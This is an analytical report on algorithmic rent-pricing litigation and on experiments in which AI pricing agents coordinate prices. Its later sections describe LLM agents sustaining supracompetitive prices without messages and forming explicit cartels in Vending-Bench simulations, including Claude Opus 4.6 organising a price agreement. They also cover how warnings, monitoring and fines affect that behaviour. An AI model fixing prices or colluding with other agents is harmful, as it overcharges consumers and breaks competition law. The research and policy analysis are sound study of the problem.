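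The institute's best objection concerns the common pricing rule. The judgment does not limit how many landlords in a city can use the same program, or how high the recommended rents can be. The right to reject a recommendation helps only a landlord that wants to charge less. In the €8.80 example, both firms are free to ignore the recommendation, but they earn more if they both partly follow it. The institute adds that a low acceptance rate proves little, because a landlord may reject a recommended rent and still charge more than it would have without one.

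In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice answered eight comments on the RealPage settlement and stood by it. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reports that the department told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem of landlords using the software to inflate rents. If that proves wrong, the department can ask for further relief during the settlement's first five years. The monitor can investigate RealPage's compliance, and the department can inspect the software's code.

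RealPage denies wrongdoing, and one of its lawyers said the government had in effect blessed "the legality of RealPage's prior and planned product changes". The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, called the case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could carry on mostly as usual. That understates the change, because the software has lost its most revealing source of data. But Taft and the institute agree that much of the business can continue.

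After the federal judgment, North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, that the state's own case against RealPage was still active.

### The landlords' settlements

The property managers' settlements are in some ways stricter than RealPage's. Cortland settled in January 2025 and had to replace RealPage's products with its own software that could not be trained or run on competitors' private data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). A court approved the settlement of Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 units, in March 2026. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News Service reports. LivCor, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle settled later, Pinnacle in September 2026.

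Property managers often manage buildings for several owners who compete with each other. A manager that pools all its clients' rents in one model can link those owners even without RealPage. The Justice Department therefore barred Willow Bridge's own software from combining rents, discounts or occupancy across owners. LivCor accepted a similar rule, but the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) lets it train its software on its clients' other private data, such as how many people visit a property.

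The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge bars outside software trained on other owners' private data, however old, but makes an exception for any product that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment. A landlord can't build its own model from competitors' year-old records, but it can license one from RealPage.

Willow Bridge also may not agree with a competing manager, even tacitly, to use a particular product. Of these terms, this one comes closest to addressing the common pricing rule, but it doesn't stop two managers from independently choosing the most popular program.

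### Did the software raise rents?

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tried to separate better forecasting from coordination in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). They compared buildings that adopted pricing software with other buildings in the same markets between 2005 and 2019. Adopters raised rents more when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak. This supports the innocent explanation that the software tracks demand better than managers do on their own. Better tracking alone may lead tenants to pay more in a boom and less in a slump.

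But rents were also higher where more landlords used the software. Calder-Wang and Kim then found that assuming landlords with the same software maximized their joint profit fitted the data better than assuming each landlord maximized its own. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment.

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate. It put the cost to tenants in buildings that used the software at an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The estimate is stronger evidence of what coordination would cost if landlords are coordinating than of whether they are.

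Calder-Wang and Kim's test is more useful on that point, though it depends on their model of what tenants want and what apartments cost to run. If landlords bought the software in cities where they expected rents to rise, some of the apparent effect would have another cause. The test also can't separate the effect of pooled data from that of a common pricing rule, since landlords who used the same program usually got both. It therefore doesn't show how much of the $25 the judgment should remove.

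RealPage's lawyer has argued that pooled data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. One plausible reason is that tenants often pay less than the advertised rent, so software that uses only advertised rents may overestimate what competitors charge. The American Antitrust Institute makes a related point from the other side of the debate: without recent local data, the software should be worse at detecting a fall in demand, and tenants would lose the quick rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim observed.

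An interim order gave RealPage 180 days to remove competitors' data from its runtime. If rents then fall where many landlords use the software, but not elsewhere, that would suggest the pooled data had helped keep rents up. If rents stay the same, the data may have been harmless, or the shared pricing rule may have been enough to keep rents up without it.

### Hotels that used the same program

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests sued several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. They argued that the licences together had raised room prices. On appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the guests no longer pursued their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and the pooling of confidential data was not at issue.

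The court ruled for the hotels in August 2025. The licences did not require a hotel to charge the recommended price or stop it from competing for guests. The court held that buying the same software as a competitor, even if the software leads to higher prices, is not in itself a restraint of trade under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

This is a sensible reading of a statute about agreements. Hotels can hire the same consultant or read the same book on pricing, and a court would struggle to say how many may do so before they break the law. But this reading leaves a shared pricing rule largely outside Section 1 unless plaintiffs can show something more. The American Antitrust Institute, which filed a brief supporting the guests, argues that shared rules can restrain competition even if competitors share no data.

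A similar suit in Atlantic City, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, has gone better for the plaintiffs, hotel guests who alleged that casino hotels had conspired through Cendyn's software. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2024, partly because the guests had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data and partly because the hotels had started using it at different times over many years. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from New Jersey, let the suit go ahead in the hotel-platform ruling that Morrison Foerster reported.

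The two appeals don't necessarily conflict. The Las Vegas guests challenged the licences themselves, while the Atlantic City guests alleged an agreement among the hotels. The later ruling concerned only the complaint, so the Atlantic City guests still have to prove that the agreement existed.

### A message in the booking system

Under European law, users of a shared platform can be treated as participants in a concerted practice without proof that they ever spoke to one another. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a common online booking system. In August 2009 the system's administrator told them through its internal mailbox that online discounts would be limited to 3 per cent, then changed the software to apply the limit. An agency could still give a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

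Lithuania's competition authority fined the company that ran the system and 30 agencies. Some agencies said they had never read the message. The Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice whether sending the message was enough to show that the agencies knew of the limit.

The Court of Justice answered that the message alone did not prove that an agency knew of the limit, because firms are presumed innocent. A national court could infer knowledge from the message together with other objective and consistent evidence, but the agency had to be able to rebut this, for instance by showing that it had not opened the message. If an agency knew of the limit, the court could presume that it took part unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the limit to the authorities or offered other evidence, such as regularly giving discounts above 3 per cent.

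*Eturas* works well for a restriction that users can see. Each agency could learn from the message what its competitors would do, and the software made them likely to do it. A pricing program that learns to recommend high rents may never show its users such a message. They might know only that many competitors have the same program, and *Eturas* does not establish that this alone is enough to find a concerted practice.

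### State laws on pricing algorithms

California and New York have amended their competition laws to explicitly cover shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bars anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price or terms.

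The definition covers public as well as private competitor data, and it applies to every industry. But using a shared program remains legal if there is no conspiracy or coercion. The change to the rules for starting a lawsuit may be more far-reaching. Plaintiffs under California's main antitrust statute no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. After *Twombly*, federal plaintiffs who can point only to similar prices often lose at the pleading stage.

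New York's law covers only rented homes but restricts the software more directly. Since December 2025, a landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on recommendations from a program that performs a "coordinating function". A program does this if it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them with an algorithm and recommends rents, lease terms or occupancy levels. The law also applies to companies that operate or license such programs. A plaintiff does not need to prove that landlords communicated directly or promised to follow the recommendations.

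Because New York doesn't exempt public data, its law may ban software that the federal judgment allows. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the ban violates its right to free speech. Connecticut's narrower law, in force since January 2026, bans rent-setting software that analyses competitors' non-public data.

Connecticut's approach is closest to a traditional limit on information exchange. Like the RealPage judgment, it lets landlords share a program that uses only public data. New York's approach would cover some of those programs too, but it might also ban software that only reads advertisements and forecasts demand. Neither would cover the arbitrary 20 per cent recommendation, because a program can give every landlord the same advice without using competitor data.

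## Whether AI agents coordinate without exchanging messages

A landlord could avoid shared software by using its own AI agent, a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions such as setting prices. If every landlord in a city did this, and each agent saw only competitors' advertised rents, an authority would find no pooled data, common adviser or messages, but rents could still rise through tacit collusion.

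Economists first tested this with much simpler programs. In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had two programs set prices against each other using Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices, keeps estimating how profitable each one is in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, punished price cuts, and then returned to the high price. Later studies suggest that some of these high prices arise because the programs stop experimenting too soon rather than because they have learned a strategy.

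Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations rose in local two-firm markets after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software helped only by forecasting demand, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern doesn't show how the programs kept margins up. They may have punished price cuts, or responded so fast that cutting a price no longer won many customers.

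### Two agents that see only prices

As a pricing tool, Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can exploit it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore repeated the experiment with agents built on GPT-4, a large language model. Such models are trained on text and can follow written instructions without further training.

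Two agents each set their own price in each of 300 periods. Each agent was given its own cost, a price above which no customer would buy, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It could also read notes it had written in the previous period. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was a program. The agents had no way to send messages.

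The two products differ slightly and cost 1 a unit to make. The competitive price is 1.47, at which each firm earns about 22 per period. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns about 34. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.92 would earn about 41 and leave the rival with about 20.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts (written instructions), running each 21 times. Both told the agent to maximize profit in the long run. One also told it not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation or retaliation.

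Over the last 50 periods, agents with the prompt about undercutting charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price of 1.92. Agents with the other prompt charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. The undercutting prompt gave agents no new information, since agents with either prompt always answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price usually sells more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to.

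A manager could write either prompt without thinking about collusion. Asking the model wouldn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

The high prices persisted when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the prompt that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little over 40 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 was less successful than GPT-4 had been with the same prompt, but its prices and profits were still well above competitive levels.

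### Changing the agents' notes

The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned price wars, nearly all about avoiding one. Agents given the prompt that led to higher prices wrote more of these sentences. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it sets prices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sentences affected prices.

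Researchers went back to twelve early periods in each of the 42 completed runs, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let that agent set its price again. They did this for both agents with three different sentences, which gave 3,024 new prices. On average, these were 0.039 higher than the originals. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

Fish and colleagues also erased the agent's other notes each time, which could itself have changed the price, but this can't explain why one kind of sentence raised prices and the other lowered them. So the notes do influence prices. The effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, and Fish and colleagues measured only the next price the agent set. Their result also doesn't show that the agent would start a price war if its rival undercut it.

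Fish and colleagues looked for evidence of retaliation by checking whether an agent's price followed its competitor's previous price. It did, and more strongly with the prompt that led to higher prices. However, as Dorner pointed out, competing firms also follow each other's prices.

### Sellers with different aims and data

Two copies of the same model with similar instructions may coordinate unusually easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and told some to maximize profit over a long horizon and others over a short one. In a separate test, one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices than the other.

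| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two agents with unequal data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

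The first three rows fit the theory of repeated games, in which impatient firms have more reason to undercut. A patient agent facing an impatient rival also has less reason to keep its own price high. But a vague instruction to care less about the future may not be enough to lower prices. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents even mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

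Giving the agents unequal data reduced the price lift from 22 to 7 per cent. Keppo and colleagues explain that an agent that can't see its rival's prices properly can't reliably detect a price cut, so its threat to punish cuts is not credible. They see this as support for the US case against RealPage. But margins rose when Coles Express gave up its petrol price feed in Australia, possibly because its rivals could then react faster. The agents in Keppo and colleagues' study set their prices at the same time, so neither could gain by reacting faster within a period.

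The larger percentage with three sellers doesn't necessarily mean better coordination, which would be surprising because more sellers usually make coordination harder. The number of sellers also changes how far prices could rise. In the game Fish and colleagues used, the monopoly price is about 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and 54 per cent above it with four. The result with five sellers is easier to interpret, because the agents failed to sustain collusion at all.

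### Mixing models from different companies

Competing firms may also buy agents from different suppliers. Lee put four sellers in a version of the same market and ran them on the cheapest Google Gemini, Anthropic Claude, OpenAI GPT and DeepSeek models. In each of 200 periods, the sellers could see everyone's prices from the last 20 periods but could not communicate. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

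In the table, 0 per cent means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100 per cent means they earned the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by the end.

| The four sellers | Share of the possible gain | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 19 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| All GPT | −15% | 0 |
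| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

The figure for GPT is negative because these agents set prices so high that the sellers lost too many customers. Their prices averaged 2.62, well above the monopoly price. An authority that looked only at profits could mistake this market for a competitive one.

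The Claude and Gemini results are striking because students in Fonseca and Normann's four-firm markets earned almost nothing when they could not communicate. But the games differ in that the cheapest firm took every customer in the student experiment, whereas a small price cut wins only some customers in Lee's market.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Lee attributes much of the pattern to each model's opening price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before both models nearly stopped adjusting them, and they tended to end higher in markets with Gemini. When Lee corrected for multiple comparisons, the evidence for any particular pair of models was weak. It was somewhat stronger for the market with one of each, where half the runs ended near the competitive price.

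In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept the price high, charging 1.85 on average to DeepSeek's 1.79, but the DeepSeek sellers earned more. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after the first 30 periods, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time. Claude sellers did so 18 per cent of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the standard account of collusion, in which firms don't undercut because they expect punishment. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and a fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. If the others rarely respond, that seller can keep much of the gain. Prices in some of these markets may have stayed high mainly because no seller tried a large cut.

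### Does anyone punish a price cut?

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) argue that high prices do not show collusion unless sellers punish cheating. To test whether AI agents punish cheating, they make one agent cheat.

They stop a simulated market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes. In one copy they force an agent to cut its price, usually by 10 per cent, for a single period. In the other they change nothing. Both copies use the same random draws, so any later difference should come from the cut. The rival's response is

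(rival's price without the cut − rival's price with the cut) / size of the cut.

If both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63, a rival that also cuts to 1.63 in the next period has a response of 1.

Even a competitive firm would partly match a rival's price cut. Suppose both firms in the two-seller market charge 2.00 and one cuts to 1.80. A firm that cared only about its current profit would charge about 1.69 against a rival at 2.00 and about 1.61 against a rival at 1.80, so it would match a little over a third of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response clearly larger than this, and for evidence that the cut is unprofitable.

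The test detects agents that are known to punish. Q-learning programs responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and language-model agents instructed to punish responded with one 1.72 times as large. In both cases, the original cut lost money.

Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned it more. They trained each agent against a different kind of rival and then paired it with a copy of itself. The table shows results from one training run for each kind of rival.

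| Rival during training | Price charged to buyers | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About 1.50 | 0 | Unclear |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 0 | Yes |
| A rival that often undercuts | 2.00 | 1 | No |

The last two pairs charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, about one and a half times the competitive level, but only the last pair punishes a rival for cutting its price. The agents in the second row learned not to undercut a rival that would copy their cuts, but they never learned to respond to a cut themselves. A firm that cuts its price from 2.00 to 1.80 against one of them raises its profit from about 33 to 42 for that period and faces no retaliation.

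Enforcement was also fragile. Of nine agents trained against the undercutting rival, only four enforced a high price with their copies. In their markets, price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, but cuts of 20 per cent were not. None learned to start the costly price war that would have stopped the rival from undercutting, because they hardly ever tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, agents learned to start them, but most did so only in situations like those where they had practised.

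Tran and Yu tested nine language-model agents in the pricing game without training them or telling them to punish price cuts, and only GPT-5.2 did. Given the prompt that had led to higher prices in Fish and colleagues' study, it matched a 10 per cent cut almost exactly. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. The sessions were shorter than Fish and colleagues' sessions. Other models wrote about price wars in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never started one.

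These results weaken the evidence from correlated prices, but language models may still be able to sustain collusion. GPT-5.2 did retaliate, and it is more capable than the small models Tran and Yu trained. The test also uses a one-period price cut, so it could miss an agent that punishes only longer cuts.

### Habits and enforced cartels

Which remedy could work depends on whether the agents punish price cuts. If they enforce a high price by matching each other's cuts, hiding their prices from one another would prevent this, at least until their own sales revealed a cut. If an agent charges twice its cost regardless of what its rival does, hiding the rival's price changes nothing. The firm would have to change the agent's instructions or training, or make it test lower prices.

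A competitor can also bring down a high price more easily when its rivals' agents don't punish undercutting. A firm that installs a better program can undercut its rivals and keep the extra customers, and the others may then have to improve their own programs. If the rivals' agents did punish undercutting, the firm would lose money and might raise its price again.

Tran and Yu also change the currency to test whether the agents have fixed pricing habits. Multiplying every cost and price by ten should multiply the agents' prices by ten too, but the agent trained against its own copy adds about 0.50 to its cost in either currency. When its cost is 1, it charges about the competitive price of 1.47. When its cost is 10, it charges about 10.50, well below the competitive price of 14.70, so the same habit can look like competition in one currency and a price war in another.

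Keppo and colleagues argue instead that policy should focus on outcomes, because high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and outcomes are the only practical thing to measure in models nobody fully understands. They are right about the harm, but an authority that measures prices can learn only that there is a problem. It also needs to know whether hiding data, changing prompts or penalising high prices would solve it.

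### What a message channel adds

Agents may be able to raise prices without exchanging messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared markets with and without messages between agents. Language models acted for five sellers and five buyers, who traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. When a buyer's bid reached a seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two. The competitive price was $90.

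In half of the 20 sessions, sellers could send one message per round to all the others. In those sessions, their asking prices stayed above $90 and became more alike. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. Another language model scored the sellers' private reasoning and rated their intent to coordinate higher when they could send messages.

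| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval | $88.06–92.87 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |
| 95% interval | $381–521 | $385–919 |

The effect on actual trades is less clear. The average price was almost $3 higher with messages, but the intervals overlap, and the sellers who exchanged messages earned less in total, probably in part because buyers refused some of their higher asking prices. Unlike the buyers in most pricing simulations, these buyers could hold out for a better offer. However, Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers who exchanged messages turned more of their high asking prices into profit towards the end, so longer sessions might have favoured them.

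Messages also let sellers reach arrangements that would be hard to make through prices alone. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions in which three sellers and three buyers could chat but were not told what to say. Some sellers proposed minimum prices, and others took turns to win the best bid. Another model, o3, rated how illegal the conduct looked out of ten. The share of games that scored at least seven ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

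When sellers could no longer chat with each other, some agreed on prices with a buyer instead. The scoring model counted this as collusion too, but a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price is usually just a sale. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the sellers' messages to one another, and they don't show how much more buyers paid because of the chat.

Agents that talk about cooperating don't necessarily enforce cooperation. Tran and Yu let agents in a simulated financial market send one message per period. Most of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no agent responded when another stopped cooperating.

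### The vending-machine cartel

The best-known example of agents coordinating through messages comes from Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. In the multi-player version, several agents run machines at the same location, which can lead to price wars, according to Futurism.

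In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price agreement with its three competitors. According to Claude World, the others were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the agreed prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked".

In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, Lee's silent sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half the competitive profit. The messages solved this problem, because agents that can talk can suggest a better price. They can also agree on different prices for different products at once.

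Enforcing an agreement is harder for AI agents than reaching one. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a later run in which every agent paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin to undercut them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. At one point Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible Sherman Act violation, but it later made similar proposals.

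How often agents form cartels also varies by model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of them were about coordination.

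These simulations show that models will use a message channel to propose fixed prices without anyone suggesting it. They are less useful for measuring how much the channel raises prices, because Andon Labs did not report matching runs without email. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents in real markets may find other ways to communicate, and so might coordinate more than the agents in their study.

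### From simulation to deployment

Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing in real markets. Fish and colleagues cite the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. But Keppo and colleagues note that these uses are too recent to have produced much public data. The German petrol study covers earlier pricing software, so it can't show how language-model agents behave in the field.

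Several features of the pricing games played without messages make coordination easier than it would be in many real markets. The same few sellers compete for hundreds of periods, no new sellers enter, and each seller usually sees every rival's exact price. A manufacturer whose rivals negotiate secret discounts would know much less about their prices, as in Stigler's account of hidden price cuts. The simulated buyers also follow a fixed formula, whereas a large real customer could threaten to leave or find another supplier.

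People also limit what agents do in real businesses. A manager can set a maximum price, reject a recommendation or replace the agent after a bad month, and the company can face fines. In the vending simulation, the agent has instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance, and no customer or competitor suffers a real loss. A model that identifies the situation as a game may behave differently in an actual shop.

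Other differences could make coordination easier in real markets. Many firms in an industry may buy agents from the same supplier, which can change a model's behaviour with an update that its customers hardly notice. The agents may also learn from years of market data instead of a few hundred periods. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than those in the silent pricing studies, and Lee used only the cheapest models and kept their reasoning to a minimum.

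Tran and Yu's test would help settle how real agents respond to price cuts, but nobody can copy a real city and its tenants. A software supplier could instead run its agent in a replica of the market, using the customer's own instructions and price history. Without access to the agent and those records, an authority would have to compare price cuts in similar real markets, which would give less precise results.

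## Alternatives to message limits tested on AI pricing agents

A ban on messages would have changed nothing in the pricing games where agents could not send any. Researchers have therefore tried warning simulated sellers, charging them for setting high prices, blocking those prices, and adding a competitor.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three such rules in the two-seller game that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The sellers were agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Some received the prompt that had produced the highest prices in the original study, and others received the prompt with a reminder about undercutting. Garra ran each combination seven times for 300 periods and averaged prices over the last 50 periods.

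| Rule | Average price, high-price prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning about a regulator | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| A third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

With the high-price prompt and no rule, the agents set prices 57 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The warning reduced this to 24 per cent, and the damages reduced it to 8 per cent.

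### Telling agents not to collude

The warning said that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, but no penalty followed. Six of the seven runs with the high-price prompt still ended above the competitive price. Switching to the undercutting prompt, with no regulator, lowered prices more than twice as much as the warning did.

Other studies found much larger effects, as well as effects in the wrong direction. Keppo and colleagues told agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and ran each condition five times. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tested similar instructions 20 times each on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The competitive price was again about 1.47 in both studies.

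| Sellers | Added instruction | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, both patient | Avoid collusion | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5-mini, one patient, one short-sighted | Avoid collusion | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5-mini, unequal data | Avoid collusion | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| GPT-5-mini, both short-sighted | Avoid collusion | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Small DeepSeek-R1 | Avoid collusion | 1.67 | 1.90 |
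| Small DeepSeek-R1 | Behaviour and thoughts will be monitored | 1.67 | 1.57 |

Neither price in the first row makes much sense for a seller, although the prompt appears to work very well. At 2.31, well above the monopoly price, each firm earns only about 7 per cent more than it would by competing. At 1.04, it earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. A firm that gave up so much profit by following the instruction would soon remove it. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to add such a prompt and that an authority may be unable to verify that they have done so.

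The DeepSeek-R1 agents told to avoid collusion charged nearly the monopoly price but earned less than before, so buyers and sellers were both worse off. When Riemer and colleagues added Wikipedia's description of a cartel, the price rose to 2.07. Profits fell to about the competitive level, so the agents were more likely confused than encouraged to price collusively by public writing about antitrust, a possibility Fish and colleagues had raised. Riemer and colleagues found that the same instructions worked better on GPT-5.4.

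### Fines that grow with the overcharge

Garra's second rule reduced the profit shown to agents when they charged too much, without changing the prompt. It draws on a 2005 model by Harrington, in which damages based on the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not change it.

The earlier market with two slightly different products shows why. Together, the firms earn €320 a week by competing at €8 and €360 by coordinating on €10. Suppose a fixed fine costs them €30 a week on average, allowing for the chance that they aren't caught. After the fine, they earn €330 at €10 and €320 at €9, so they go on charging €10. A fine that cost more than €40 a week would make coordination less profitable than competing, but a smaller one doesn't lower the price.

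If damages replace the fine and cost the firms, on average, a quarter of the overcharge on every unit, they also come to €30 a week at a price of €10. But these damages fall if the firms lower their price, so their best joint price drops to about €9.33. If the expected damages double, the best joint price is €8, and the firms gain nothing by coordinating. Kaplow's proposed fine has the same advantage because it also grows with the harm.

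Garra's regulator kept a running total of damages for each agent. Every period, 10 per cent of the old total lapsed, and the regulator added 15 per cent of the new overcharge, measured from the competitive price and multiplied by the units sold. It then deducted from the agent's profit

chance of detection × running total.

The chance of detection rose when the average price over 25 periods was well above the competitive level, or when the price had just increased. If both agents had kept charging the monopoly price, the chance would have been 66 per cent, and the deduction would have cut each agent's profit from about 34 to 17, less than the 22 each would have earned by competing.

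The same formula is more lenient towards moderate overcharges. At a shared price of 1.65, each agent would have kept about 27, yet the agents ended at 1.51. They didn't know the formula and saw only their reduced profits. Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. They may have moved away from prices that kept earning less, without finding the best price under the new rule.

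Fines don't always have this effect. Riemer and colleagues had another language model act as a "warden" that could fine the sellers. Its fines came to a few per cent of profit, and the average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. Agents may need larger or more predictable penalties before they change their prices.

### A third seller

Garra's third seller was a program that chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. It didn't try to undercut the two agents or follow their price increases, so customers had an alternative when the agents raised their prices. With this seller in the market, both agents charged less than the new competitive price of 1.39.

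Adding a third seller produced the largest fall in price, but this is weak evidence that the agents stopped coordinating. With the third seller present, even two perfectly coordinated agents would have done best to charge only about 1.56, compared with 1.92 before, so much of the benefit could come from ordinary competition. An authority can block a merger or remove a barrier to entry, but it usually can't add a competitor whenever prices look high.

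### Published rules and penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested rules in a market where two firms chose how much to make of two products. Firms in such a market can coordinate by dividing it so that each dominates one product. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, with each model paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. The study scored each run from 0 (no sign of division) to 4 (severe division) by comparing the firms' specialisation and dominance of products with the levels expected under competition.

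Some agents had no rules, some had a written ban on collusion and market division, and a third group had published rules that a separate program enforced. When output followed a suspicious pattern, the program first issued a warning. It could then fine a firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspend it from the market for a few rounds. Firms could return to good standing if the pattern ended.

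| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Each column covers 90 runs. Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairings, but the written prohibition raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, from 2.93 to 3.60. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, an instruction to avoid collusion had lowered the same model's prices almost to cost, so an instruction that works in one kind of market can fail in another.

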